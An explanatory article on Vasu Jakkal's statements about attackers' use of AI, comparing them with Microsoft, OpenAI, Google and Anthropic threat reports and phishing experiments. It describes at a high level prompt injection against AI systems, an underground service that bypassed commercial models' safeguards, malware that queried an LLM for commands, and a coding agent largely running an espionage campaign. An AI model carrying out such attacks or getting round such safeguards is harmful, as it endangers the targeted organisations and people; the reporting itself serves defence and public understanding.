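# Vasu Jakkal on how attackers use AI: phishing, deepfakes and state-linked hackers

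## Who Vasu Jakkal is and what Jakkal has said about AI and attackers

Vasu Jakkal is a technology executive who helped lead Microsoft's security business from July 2020 to mid-2026. In those years Jakkal was one of the company's main public voices on how criminals and governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to break into computer systems and deceive their users.

Jakkal was a corporate vice president at Microsoft and worked mostly on strategy, marketing and growth. The duties included overall strategy, product positioning, media relations and helping engineers plan what Microsoft would build, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Vasu Jakkal Reveals Security Leadership Role Departure*, which draws on Jakkal's LinkedIn profile. Kumar (2026), in *Microsoft’s Vasu Jakkal named among top ten technology influencers*, put the security business's revenue at more than $20 billion a year. Before joining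 Microsoft, Jakkal held similar jobs, spending about three years at the networking company Brocade, ending in 2017 as vice president of corporate marketing and strategy, and then about three years as chief marketing officer of the cybersecurity company FireEye.

Journalists sometimes gave Jakkal's role at Microsoft a grander name, such as "security boss" or "Global Head of Security". The overall head of Microsoft Security was Charlie Bell until February 2026, when Hayete Gallot took over, as Nadella (2026) told staff in *Updates in two of our core priorities*. Microsoft's analysts did the research on attackers, so Jakkal's statements are a business leader's account of their work.

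On 30 June 2026, the last day of Microsoft's financial year, Jakkal announced the decision to leave the company in a LinkedIn post. The post did not mention a next job, according to CRN, and none had been announced by early December 2026.

### From the analysts to the conference stage

A threat actor is a person or group that carries out cyberattacks. Security analysts name the ones they track, and they call a group state-linked if they believe it works for or with a government. Many attacks start with phishing, deceptive messages meant to make people reveal credentials, open malware (harmful software) or send money. Spear-phishing is tailored to one target. Other attacks start with a password attack, an automated attempt to log in with guessed or stolen passwords.

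A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that writes, translates, summarises and codes on request. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. An AI agent uses an LLM to carry out tasks with some independence, whereas a chatbot mainly answers questions. A deepfake is audio, video or an image made with AI to imitate a real person, and voice cloning is the audio form.

Microsoft Threat Intelligence is the team that tracks and researches threat actors. Much of its data comes from Microsoft products that record sign-ins, emails and other events on customers' systems. Its findings appear in technical posts and, for a wider audience, in *Cyber Signals*, a periodic briefing that Jakkal introduced and promoted, and the yearly *Microsoft Digital Defense Report*. Executives then repeat sentences and figures from these publications in interviews and speeches.

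The events of February 2024 make that route fairly easy to follow. Analysts at Microsoft and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had found five state-linked groups using LLMs. Microsoft summarised the work in *Navigating cyberthreats and strengthening defenses in the era of AI* (2024), the sixth issue of *Cyber Signals*. Bret Arsenault, the company's chief cybersecurity adviser, signed the introduction. Jakkal signed the blog post announcing the issue, and in the following months repeated parts of it to journalists and on stage.

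Analysts had written in the briefing that their research with OpenAI had "not identified significant attacks employing the LLMs we monitor closely". Jakkal kept that sentence in the signed post, but it is missing from Microsoft's *Cyber Signals* (2024), an unsigned version for Switzerland. The Swiss text also uses stronger language. Jakkal's post describes attackers as "looking to AI" to "enhance their productivity", while the Swiss text describes them as "harnessing AI to develop more sophisticated attack strategies", including automated attacks and convincing deepfakes. On its own, the Swiss text gives a more alarming picture than the research supported, though no evidence links Jakkal personally to the changes.

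The briefing's passage on fraud, which is separate from the findings on the five groups, includes the claim that three seconds of recorded speech are enough to imitate anyone's voice. Jakkal left this claim out of the February post but used it in a keynote three months later.

### The main statements, 2024 to 2026

The earliest and most restrained of the statements is in Microsoft's *Cyber Signals* post of 14 February 2024, where Jakkal described what the five groups had done with LLMs as "incremental early moves". Jakkal wrote that attackers with very different motives share certain tasks: researching victims, improving code, and getting help with human and programming languages. LLMs help with all of these. The same post presented AI as a way to defeat attacks "at machine speed" and to make up for a shortage of security staff.

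That spring Jakkal made much the same case to Quartz, saying that attackers were using LLMs to be more productive, as business teams do, and that the research with OpenAI had found no novel techniques. Jakkal also said attackers could use LLMs to crack passwords better, make deepfakes and spread misinformation, which went beyond what the five groups had done. Jakkal attributed the persistence of phishing to human nature: "What makes us human is our vulnerability, our curiosity."

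Jakkal's tone was darker in May 2024 at the RSA Conference, a large annual security meeting in San Francisco. According to ITPro's *Microsoft security boss warns AI insecurity 'unprecedented' as tech goes mainstream* (2024), Jakkal described "one of the most complex threat landscapes ever", in which AI helps attackers produce new malware variants quickly, guess passwords with more context and prey on curiosity. Jakkal also warned of attacks on AI systems themselves, such as corrupting a model or slipping hostile instructions into its input. ITPro's account of the speech does not include the finding of no significant attacks.

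Other people at that conference described a smaller present threat. Security Management's *Meeting the AI Moment* (2024) cited the telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, which found that AI was not widely responsible for incidents in 2023. Matthew Olsen, then an assistant US attorney general, called AI "just an accelerant", which is close to what Jakkal had told Quartz. The keynote was mostly about what AI could do for attackers and the Verizon data were about what had already happened, so they don't strictly conflict, though a listener could easily have confused the two.

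Jakkal's article for Microsoft Canada, *How AI is Transforming Cybersecurity*, is undated, but Jakkal cites a Canadian threat assessment for 2025–2026 and an attack count for 2024, so it probably dates from late 2024 or early 2025. It opens with steep rises in password attacks and in the number of threat actors that Microsoft tracks. Jakkal then describes AI as an "essential component" of defence, with Microsoft's assistant Security Copilot as the main example. Jakkal does not claim that attackers' use of AI caused the rises, although the order of the paragraphs can give that impression.

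On 24 March 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced AI agents for Security Copilot. According to the announcement, cyberattacks had "surpassed human capacity" and "establishing AI agents is a necessity for modern security". IDM's *Microsoft Tackles "Shadow AI" with New Security Tools* attributes this sentence to Jakkal by name. In TechRadar's *Another pair of eyes*, an interview about the same launch, Jakkal connected the volume of attacks to AI more directly than in the Canadian article. TechRadar paraphrases Jakkal as saying that AI was increasing the number of attacks and making them easier to launch, and quotes Jakkal as saying "there's no way humans can scale to keep up with these challenges".

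Five weeks later, at the RSA Conference, Jakkal gave another keynote, which Microsoft had scheduled for 28 April 2025. The conference's abstract, *Security in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), is entirely about what agents could do for defenders. ITPro's *RSAC Conference Day One* quotes Jakkal calling security AI's best use case, "or definitely the most serious". Friedman's *Microsoft executive calls for security considerations to address agentic artificial intelligence* (2025) focuses on a different part of the talk, where Jakkal said that "AI must start with security", beginning with what an agent may do, what it has access to and whom it should work with.

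By March 2026, protecting AI agents had become central to Jakkal's message. Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI end to end* (2026), a post that AI Era's *Secure Agentic AI End-to-End* credits to Jakkal, calls for security to become "ambient and autonomous, just like the AI it protects". Microsoft's *Security innovation for the agentic era* explains that ambient security is part of every system from the start, and autonomous security leaves more of the analysis and response to AI. Jakkal used the phrase that month in a keynote at the RSAC Conference, shared with Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, a government official from the United Arab Emirates.

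Acohido (2026) reported in *RSAC 2026* that Jakkal's keynote cited a forecast by the market researcher IDC of 1.3 billion AI agents in operation by 2028. ITPro's *Observability will be key to agentic AI safety, says Microsoft Security exec* (2026) adds that Jakkal wanted companies to be able to see what their agents are doing. According to Conference Intel's *Ambient and Autonomous Security*, an AI-written summary, Jakkal also warned that older defences cannot cope with AI-powered attacks at machine speed, though the wording may not be Jakkal's. Recordings of the 2025 and 2026 keynotes are on YouTube.

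In one of the last interviews before Jakkal's departure, CRN's *Microsoft’s Vasu Jakkal On Why AI Agents Need Human-Level Security Controls* (2026), Jakkal said companies should give agents the protection they have long given people.

### The argument and how its emphasis moved

In most of these remarks, Jakkal argues that AI makes existing attacks faster, cheaper and more convincing. Jakkal sees people as the weak point because curiosity and trust lead them to click, and says defenders need AI too because there are too few of them to handle the volume of attacks by hand.

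The claim about speed and cost has lasted best inside Microsoft. Sherrod DeGrippo, who runs the company's global threat intelligence, gave the briefing on attackers at the 2026 conference, rather than Jakkal. According to Microsoft's account of the briefing, attackers still used familiar tactics, such as phishing and stolen credentials, but carried them out more efficiently. By then, Microsoft's analysts had seen attackers use AI at every stage of an attack, whereas earlier they had mostly seen it used in preparation. In a summary of the 2026 *Digital Defense Report* on its *cloud security* page, Microsoft says AI reduces the time, expertise and money attackers need.

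Jakkal's emphasis changed from year to year. In 2024 the subject was largely attackers typing requests into chatbots to find information, fix code and polish messages. In 2025 it was AI agents that would do a defender's routine work. In 2026 it was agents as a new population inside companies, each with access that an attacker might hijack. The change followed the technology, since agents had gone from demonstrations to ordinary business software. As a result, the later keynotes contain less information about what attackers were doing, and the 2024 statements and the analysts' own reports are more useful for that.

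The last step of the argument depends least on the others. If 30 billion phishing emails a year are too many for people to sort, software that sorts them well would be worth having even if no criminal had ever used an LLM. Evidence that attackers do use LLMs would not by itself show that AI agents are the right answer.

### The commercial interest

Microsoft sells the remedy that Jakkal recommended. The clearest example is the March 2025 announcement, in which Microsoft called AI agents a necessity while introducing six of its own and five from partner companies. The announcement cites the figure of 30 billion phishing emails right before it introduces an agent that sorts phishing alerts. A footnote attributes the figure to "Microsoft internal data".

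Most of Jakkal's other statements appeared alongside news or claims about Microsoft products. The March 2026 post came with a long list of launches, and SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft outlines agentic AI security strategy* (2026) covered it as a product strategy. The June 2026 interview accompanied an expansion of Agent 365, Microsoft's tool for managing agents. Even the careful February 2024 post included what amounted to a sales claim, that users of the company's security assistant were 44% more accurate and 26% faster.

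Microsoft published the method behind that figure at the back of the briefing, which helps readers judge how far to trust the promotional claims. The company's economists ran a randomised trial with 149 people, gave the assistant to some of them, and compared the results. The design is respectable, but the participants were security novices with basic IT skills, chosen to show how the tool helps people new to the career. The trial therefore can't support the claim at the front of the briefing that the tool helps analysts "regardless of their expertise level". Jakkal's post describes the participants only as "users".

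Microsoft's commercial interest does not make the claims about attackers false. The company sees attacks on a very large number of customers, and few other organisations could count them. The February 2024 finding of no significant attacks also ran against that interest, which is a reason to give it more weight than a frightening statistic from the same source. The commercial interest has more effect on which figures are used in a keynote, which qualifications are left out, and how closely a figure is tied to a product. Outsiders usually cannot check the counts because the data are internal, so they have to look for other companies, governments or experiments that found the same thing.

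The claim that AI agents are a "necessity" is harder to support than any statement about attackers. Establishing it would require comparing organisations that use AI agents with similar ones that rely on other measures, and the 2023 trial of an assistant on novices did not make that comparison. Microsoft's own briefing lists a much older measure, multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Microsoft estimates that it cuts the risk of an account takeover by more than 99%.

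## How state-linked groups use language models

Jakkal's 2024 statements about governments and LLMs are based on research that Microsoft and OpenAI published on 14 February that year. Microsoft gave the details in a technical post, *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI*, and OpenAI released a shorter companion statement, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*.

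### How the two companies found the groups

Microsoft Threat Intelligence was tracking more than 300 threat actors at the time, and it believed 160 of them were state-linked. Its analysts recognise a group partly by its infrastructure, meaning the servers, accounts and online identities it uses in attacks. They collected activity from infrastructure they had already tied to known groups and shared it with OpenAI, and the two companies looked for matching use of OpenAI's services. OpenAI then closed the accounts they found.

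Starting from known groups made it easier to say who was behind a request. Many of the requests look innocent on their own. A student might ask how radar imaging works, and the question stands out only when it comes from infrastructure tied to Russian military intelligence.

The same starting point limits what the research could find. It would miss a group that Microsoft had never identified, a known group working from new infrastructure, and any use of other companies' models. It also could not detect the use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, because no provider sees those requests. Microsoft called the five groups a sample of what it had observed, and neither company said how many accounts or requests were involved, so readers can't tell whether these groups used LLMs every day or only tried them out.

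### What the five groups wanted

Microsoft names state-linked groups after weather, using Blizzard for Russia, Sleet for North Korea, Sandstorm for Iran and Typhoon for China.

Forest Blizzard is a Russian military intelligence group also known as APT28 or Fancy Bear. It asked language models about satellite communications and radar imaging, which Microsoft thought might relate to the war in Ukraine, and for help with basic scripts (short programs that automate a task). Emerald Sleet, a North Korean group, had been posing as universities and charities to get information from experts on North Korea. It used language models to find such experts, draft text probably meant for spear-phishing, and ask about publicly known software flaws.

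The requests from Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft connects to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, were more openly hostile. The group generated phishing emails, including one that pretended to come from an international development agency and another meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built. It also asked for help with code and with avoiding detection on a computer it had broken into.

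Both Chinese groups seemed to be exploring uses for LLMs. Charcoal Typhoon used them to research companies and security tools, fix code, and get help with translation and with commands to use after a break-in. Salmon Typhoon, which has a history of targeting US defence contractors, used LLMs much like a search engine, asking about intelligence agencies, notable people and regional politics. When it asked for code that appeared to have a malicious purpose, the model declined.

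Microsoft sorted the requests into categories so that other analysts could describe such behaviour in the same terms. It was working with MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains widely used catalogues of attackers' techniques, to add the categories to those catalogues.

| Category | What it covers | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Scripting | Writing or fixing short programs | All five |
| Reconnaissance | Gathering information on targets, technologies and weaknesses | Forest Blizzard, Emerald Sleet, Charcoal Typhoon, Salmon Typhoon |
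| Social engineering | Writing or translating messages meant to deceive or win over a target | Emerald Sleet, Crimson Sandstorm, Charcoal Typhoon |
| Operational commands | Working inside a system after a break-in | Charcoal Typhoon, Salmon Typhoon |
| Vulnerability research | Understanding known software flaws | Emerald Sleet |
| Evading detection | Hiding malicious activity from security software | Crimson Sandstorm |
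| Technical translation | Translating computing terms and papers | Salmon Typhoon |

An appendix to the post lists nine categories of LLM use, four of which appear in none of the group profiles, including getting around security features such as two-factor authentication. Microsoft says that the appendix also draws on "other potential misuse", so it partly lists things to watch for. Reading it alone would give an exaggerated idea of what the five groups had done.

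### The central finding and how others retold it

The analysts found no significant attacks, a term Microsoft did not define. They also had seen no "particularly novel or unique" attack techniques resulting from the use of AI. OpenAI added that the groups' activity was consistent with earlier tests by outside security experts, which had found that its GPT-4 model offered attackers "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what public tools without AI could already do.

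Jakkal's post summarized the analysts' findings fairly. Its phrase "incremental early moves" is a light edit of their "early-stage, incremental moves". Jakkal named the five groups but did not say what each had asked for, so readers of the post alone could not see how ordinary most of the requests were. The post also left out the conclusion about novelty, which Jakkal later gave Quartz.

Quartz quotes Jakkal as saying that what these attackers do comes down to "finding information and directly launching these attacks". The research supports the claim about finding information much better than the one about launching attacks. In its own summary, Quartz goes further than Jakkal did and states that the five groups had used AI tools "to carry out cyberattacks".

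ITPro's headline, "Microsoft and OpenAI warn state-backed threat actors are using generative AI en masse ...", overstated Microsoft's findings. Microsoft had described five of the 160 state-linked groups it tracked. The five were a sample, but they are still not evidence of mass use. The article's first sentence is more modest, saying the groups were "attempting to use" AI to improve their attacks, but the article never mentions that the analysts had found no significant attacks using AI. It also says Emerald Sleet broke into experts' accounts with AI-enhanced emails, whereas Microsoft had said only that the group generated text likely to be for such emails.

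### What changed in 2025

Google reached much the same conclusion a year later, with a larger set of groups. Its January 2025 report, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, covered the use of its Gemini models during 2024. According to TechTarget, Google identified state-linked groups from more than 20 countries, none of which had found novel techniques. IBTimes UK's *Google Gemini AI Successfully Defends Against Hackers* counts more than ten Iranian groups, twenty Chinese and nine North Korean, with the Iranians the heaviest users. The groups mostly wanted help with reconnaissance, research on software flaws and writing content, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google report finds state-based hackers are using AI for research* (2025). Because Google studied its own service rather than OpenAI's, its findings independently support what Jakkal had told Quartz.

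The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published in November by the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), described malware that Forest Blizzard had used against Ukraine in June. The program was disguised as an image generator. While the victim used it, it sent requests to an LLM and ran the commands it received to collect documents and information about the computer. Google said this was the first time it had seen malware query an LLM in a live operation.

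Malware has stolen documents for decades, but in this case a model wrote the commands on demand, so they were not in the program itself. Security software often recognises malware by its fixed content, so this method could make detection harder. Forest Blizzard's malware used Qwen, an open-weight model, through the hosting platform Hugging Face, probably with stolen access credentials. This shows a gap in the 2024 research, because a search of OpenAI's accounts would not have found that activity.

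Much of the evidence in Google's report is still about attackers using AI for productivity, although Google wrote that they were "no longer" using it just for that. In one case, a suspected Chinese group asked Gemini for help at several stages of an intrusion, which Google described as similar to what it had found in January. A piece of malware in the report, which sent Gemini requests to rewrite its code, was unfinished and could not yet compromise a victim's device.

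Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, described a more drastic case that same month in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. A group that Anthropic believed was working for the Chinese state used Claude's coding agent against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack.

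Some outside security researchers doubted the account because Anthropic had not published technical traces, such as server addresses, that would let others check it. The percentage is also the company's own estimate of how much of the work the AI did, not of how well the attacks worked. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude sometimes made up login details or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. If the account is broadly right, though, the attackers' use of AI went well beyond the "incremental early moves" of February 2024.

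### From assistants to automated attacks in 2026

By early 2026, state-linked groups were routinely using LLMs. The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) called LLMs "essential tools" for government-backed groups, though Google had still not seen LLMs give them "breakthrough capabilities". One Chinese group was using Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research.

Google could also now connect some requests to later attacks, whereas in 2024 Microsoft could usually identify only the likely purpose of a piece of text. One threat actor, which Google did not link to a country, used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and account credentials. Soon afterwards, Google saw it send phishing messages to all of those accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector.

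Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026), published on 6 March, is the successor to the 2024 research. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware research, lists Microsoft Threat Intelligence as the author in its entry of the same name (2026), so this is the analysts' work and not a statement by Jakkal. The analysts wrote that most malicious use of AI still consisted of producing text, code or media, while people chose the targets and decided what to deploy. They had seen early experiments with AI agents but no large-scale use, which they attributed mainly to the agents' unreliability and to operational difficulties.

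The post's main examples are North Korean. Jasper Sleet is Microsoft's name for one set of North Korean remote IT workers who get hired at foreign companies under false identities. They used AI to study job adverts, write CVs and alter photographs. Once hired, they used it to answer emails and technical questions well enough to keep the job. An honest employee might use a chatbot for much of this, and the harm comes from the false identity and the access the job gives. Microsoft says it has disrupted thousands of accounts connected with such schemes.

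Another North Korean group, Coral Sleet, had gone further, using AI agents to create fake company websites, set up servers, and test and deploy malware. Some of the evidence that AI had helped write its malware came from the code, which contained emojis and chatty comments of the kind LLMs often produce. Such clues can reveal AI use even when the attacker runs a model privately, but they are weaker evidence than a provider's records because people can write that way too. The post takes its example of research into software flaws, by Emerald Sleet, from the earlier February 2024 report.

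A few weeks later, Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) said that attackers had embedded AI in how they plan and sustain attacks. Like the March post, it said there was "typically a human-in-the-loop". But it said that the barrier to launching sophisticated attacks "has collapsed", leaving them within reach of a motivated individual with the right tools. The March post had said only that AI lowers the barriers. The stronger claim would need evidence of unskilled people carrying out sophisticated attacks. The main criminal case in the April post, a large phishing service run as a subscription business, does not provide that evidence.

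Both posts describe spring 2026, and later reports have made parts of them out of date. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving to the "industrial-scale application" of AI. Security Affairs' *Google warns artificial intelligence is accelerating cyberattacks and zero-day exploits* quotes Google as saying that it had also found the first zero-day exploit it believed someone had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is a way to attack using a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Criminals were behind this exploit, but Google wrote that Chinese and North Korean groups had shown "significant interest" in using AI to find flaws.

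By September, both state-linked groups and criminals were increasingly using AI to automate and scale their attacks, according to Google research covered in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026).

Google's analysts believe a November cyberattack was the first that AI ran with no person involved at any stage of the intrusion. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the attackers' system watched for security fixes in widely used software. When a fix appeared, the system worked out which flaw it repaired, wrote an exploit and launched it, presumably at sites that had not yet installed the fix. The targets included French media, entertainment and education websites. In Anthropic's 2025 case, people were still needed at the main decision points.

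Google did not attribute this attack to a state. It inferred from comments in the code that the attackers spoke Russian, but their language is weak evidence of who they worked for. The closest state-linked parallel in Otto's account is a group with ties to China that was building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage.

Otto also reports that Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The count does not show how many AI helped to find. Otto adds that after the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, most of them probably AI-generated and most of them useless.

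In 2024, Jakkal repeated the conclusion that attackers had shown no novel techniques. That was sound then but is now out of date. The evidence for full automation is still thin, and the clearest example has no known link to a government.

### How far disabling accounts still works

All three AI companies respond to misuse mainly by closing accounts, improving their safeguards and sharing what they learn. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case described.

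Closing an attacker's account interrupts their work, and monitoring it first can reveal useful information. Google reported in November 2025 that an Iranian group had asked Gemini for help with a script that contained an encryption key and the address of the group's control server. Google used these details to disrupt the wider campaign. It would not have seen them in this way if the group had run a model privately.

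OpenAI conceded in 2024 that it could not stop every instance of misuse, and a banned group can go to another provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes users, apparently from China, who seem to have used or tried to use models from both OpenAI and another American company, partly in connection with a surveillance operation. CyberScoop noted in its coverage of Google's later findings that state-sponsored groups used Gemini as "one tool among many" in nearly all cases. Microsoft's 2024 principles include warning other providers when it sees a threat actor using their AI. This helps when groups move between providers, but not when attackers run models themselves. The automated attack that Google reported in November 2026 used locally hosted models alongside leading commercial ones.

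The effect of banning a state-linked group from the best commercial models depends on how far open-weight models are behind them. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that they were six to seven months behind on cyber tasks (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). If that is right, a ban delays the group's access to a given level of skill by roughly half a year. The delay could be longer because the group also needs hardware and people who can run the model, but a government can usually pay for both.

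Half a year still helps if defenders use it to find and fix flaws first. Commercial models also remain attractive to attackers. Google's February 2026 report describes an underground service that claimed to have its own model but relied on commercial ones whose safeguards it had bypassed.

The five groups whose accounts OpenAI closed in February 2024 probably lost little, because search engines and ordinary software could do most of what they had asked for. A ban now takes away a more valuable tool, but only temporarily. Groups that switch to running models on their own machines also disappear from the account records behind many of these reports, so a provider's statement that it has seen no significant attacks is less reassuring today than it was in 2024.

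## Phishing, cloned voices and deepfakes

An AI company's account records can show that Emerald Sleet or Crimson Sandstorm wrote phishing text with an LLM, but finding out whether anyone falls for such text takes experiments on people. Such experiments can test two claims Jakkal made in her 2024 RSA keynote. ITPro reported her as saying that attackers could use AI to "prey on what makes us human - our curiosity" through phishing, and that "a three-second voice sample can train a GenAI model to sound like anyone".

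### What AI changes in phishing

Ordinary phishing takes little effort because the sender does no research and sends everyone the same text. Spear-phishing works better but takes more work, because the sender has to research each target and write a fluent, natural message that fits that person's life, all of which an LLM can do.

That could help attackers in two ways, which headline figures often don't separate. AI emails might fool a larger share of recipients, or they might fool the same share for much less money. An AI email that works no better than a skilled person's still saves money if it costs a few cents and replaces half an hour's work. Experiments usually measure the first effect by the click rate, the share of recipients who click the link in the email.

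### Where the 54% figure comes from

Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) put the click rate for phishing emails automated with AI at 54%, compared with 12% for ordinary ones. An endnote attributes these figures to a university experiment, although they appear to describe real attacks.

For that experiment, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails and randomly assigned them to four groups. The control group got a generic email adapted from real spam, and 12% clicked. The second group got an email written by human experts that invited them to apply for research projects, and 54% clicked. For the third group, an AI system searched the web for each person, built a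 profile and wrote an individual email without human help, and 54% also clicked. For the fourth group, a person could correct the AI's work before the email went out, and 56% clicked.

Microsoft left out the results for the human experts. The full results show that tailored emails do much better than generic ones, whether a person or an AI writes them, but not that AI is more persuasive than a skilled person. A reader who sees only the 54% and 12% figures is likely to credit AI with the whole difference.

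The groups were also tiny. The percentages correspond to 3 people clicking in the control group and 13 or 14 in each of the others, so the true click rate for the AI emails could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. The gap between tailored and generic emails is large enough to remain convincing despite this uncertainty, but either the AI or the experts could easily be more effective even though they tied here.

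The tie is also a little misleading because the AI wrote a separate email for each person, while the experts sent one email to their whole group. That email worked because everyone in the group had some connection to a university, but the experts might have done better had they written to each person individually.

The researchers took about 34 minutes per person to do the same searching and writing by hand for four targets. The AI system needed no human time and cost roughly four cents per email. It found accurate and useful information on 88% of the participants and picked the wrong person for 4%, though participants had made the search easier by stating their university and field when they signed up.

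Microsoft also repeated the researchers' estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. That number comes from an economic model that assumes each successful attack brings in $136 and uses the share of clicks that turn into money in ordinary marketing. It also counts 15 minutes of labour for every generic email, though criminals can send the same email to thousands of people. As a result, ordinary phishing never makes a profit in the model, which is hard to reconcile with how common it is. AI very probably makes tailored phishing more profitable, but the figure of 50 deserves little weight.

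A journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same 101 participants and click rates, so it is not a second experiment. The experiment used AI models from 2024.

### A larger test on university staff

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much bigger test on 7,741 staff at TU Braunschweig, a German university, during a two-week phishing-awareness exercise. Their AI system started with only an email address, searched the web for its owner and wrote a message tailored to that person. For comparison, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote 100 individual emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

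| Type of email | Click rate, Heiding and colleagues | Click rate, Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | Not tested | 3.7% |
| Tailored by human experts | 54% | 24.2% |
| Tailored by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Tailored by AI, with human corrections | 56% | Not tested |

The generic AI email did no better than the generic human one. The comparison isn't perfect because the two had different subjects (a staff survey and a password reset), but it suggests that fluent language alone helped the attacker little, while tailoring the emails helped much more.

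Czybik and colleagues conclude that tailoring phishing emails with AI almost triples the click rate. This probably overstates the effect, because most of the generic emails went to staff with no public information online, who may click less anyway. As a check, the researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 staff who did have public information online. Their click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% and averaged about 6%. The rate for AI-tailored emails was a little less than double that average.

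Here the human expert did far better than the AI, likely in part because this expert, unlike those in the 2024 experiment, wrote to each person separately. Another likely reason is that the researchers used small open-weight models on a single graphics card, both for privacy and to imitate an attacker who avoids commercial services. When they tried ChatGPT on a few volunteers, it built better profiles, so stronger models would probably have scored above 10%. The university had also warned staff that an exercise was coming, which should have lowered all the click rates.

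Success and cost should be considered separately. At these rates, a human expert who wrote to 1,000 people would get about 240 clicks after almost 117 hours of work, while the AI system would get about 100 clicks for $30. The expert is still the better choice for an attacker who wants one particular minister's password, but the AI suits an attacker who wants any working account at a large organisation, since one click may be enough to get in.

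Staff with the longest online profiles clicked on 6.3% of the AI's tailored emails, about half the rate of other staff. The researchers found that when the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased more and relied less on the specific facts that make a message feel personal. These staff may also be warier in general, although they clicked on generic emails only slightly less often than others did.

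A smaller study from the same year, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), asked people to judge phishing emails. They rated AI-written emails based on social media data as somewhat more realistic than real phishing emails from an industry collection. The more personal an AI email seemed, the less suspicious they found it. Because the participants were examining emails for a study, their ratings support the finding on tailoring but are weak evidence of how many people would click when busy.

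### Whether software can catch the emails

Jakkal argues more broadly that defenders need AI too, and phishing is one of the better cases for it. In the test by Czybik and colleagues, the German university's commercial spam filter and threat-management system flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails. When Heiding and colleagues asked an LLM to look for anything suspicious in 363 phishing emails, it caught 97%. Its lowest detection rate was 81%, on everyday phishing.

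The LLM raised no false alarms, but the researchers gave it only 18 legitimate emails. A filter that wrongly flagged one in ten legitimate emails would still have about a one in seven chance of making no mistakes on a sample that small. For a company like Microsoft, which screens about 5 billion emails a day, even a far lower error rate would produce a huge number of false alarms. The experiment justifies trying LLMs as filters, but it doesn't show that they are ready to run a mail system.

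BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part in the German study, advises organisations to assume that tailored phishing will eventually compromise some accounts and to limit what an attacker can do with them.

### Curiosity as the weak point

The experiments support Jakkal's view that phishing persists because of human nature, but curiosity is only part of the reason. About 40% of the people who explained their reaction to the AI emails in the 2024 experiment said personal details had made them trust the message. One participant was looking for a job in the field the email mentioned. That is closer to ambition, or to ordinary trust in something relevant, than to curiosity.

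Attacks that use AI as bait show more clearly how attackers exploit curiosity. In June 2026 Microsoft described campaigns that imitated well-known AI products. In April, the Chinese company DeepSeek had previewed a new model, and within hours an attacker posted a fake installer on the code-sharing site GitHub. The first victim downloaded it about four hours later and got software that steals passwords. Other campaigns relied on worry. One sent up to 100,000 emails in a day, some warning people that they would lose their ChatGPT subscription unless they updated their payment details.

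Microsoft wrote in September that attackers were using the same urgency, curiosity and impersonation as ever, and that "what has changed is the wrapper". Its analysts did not claim that AI had written these emails, so the campaigns are evidence that people are curious about AI, not that attackers are using AI to exploit curiosity.

Some very successful tricks hardly need AI. One is ClickFix, in which a fake error message or job application persuades people to paste a harmful command into their own computer. In the year to June 2025, it was the most common way into the systems that Microsoft's Defender Experts service monitors. It accounted for 47% of the attacks in the service's alerts to customers, compared with 35% for phishing.

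### Three seconds of speech

The three-second figure probably comes from Microsoft's own research. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen et al., 2023) presented VALL-E, a system that reads text aloud in a person's voice using a three-second recording of them.

VALL-E works somewhat like an LLM, but it predicts pieces of sound instead of words. It first converts the voice sample into numerical codes, 75 sets of eight for every second, so three seconds of speech become 1,800 numbers. One model then predicts the first code in each set for the new speech, using the sounds in the new text and the sample's codes. A second model fills in the other seven codes, which carry finer detail, and a decoder turns the codes into audio.

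The model imitates the sample without being changed by it, much as a chatbot can copy the style of a letter that a user pastes in. It had already been trained on 60,000 hours of English speech from more than 7,000 people, so an attacker with access to the finished model needs only the sample. Jakkal's word "train" is therefore loose, though the mistake makes little difference to a victim.

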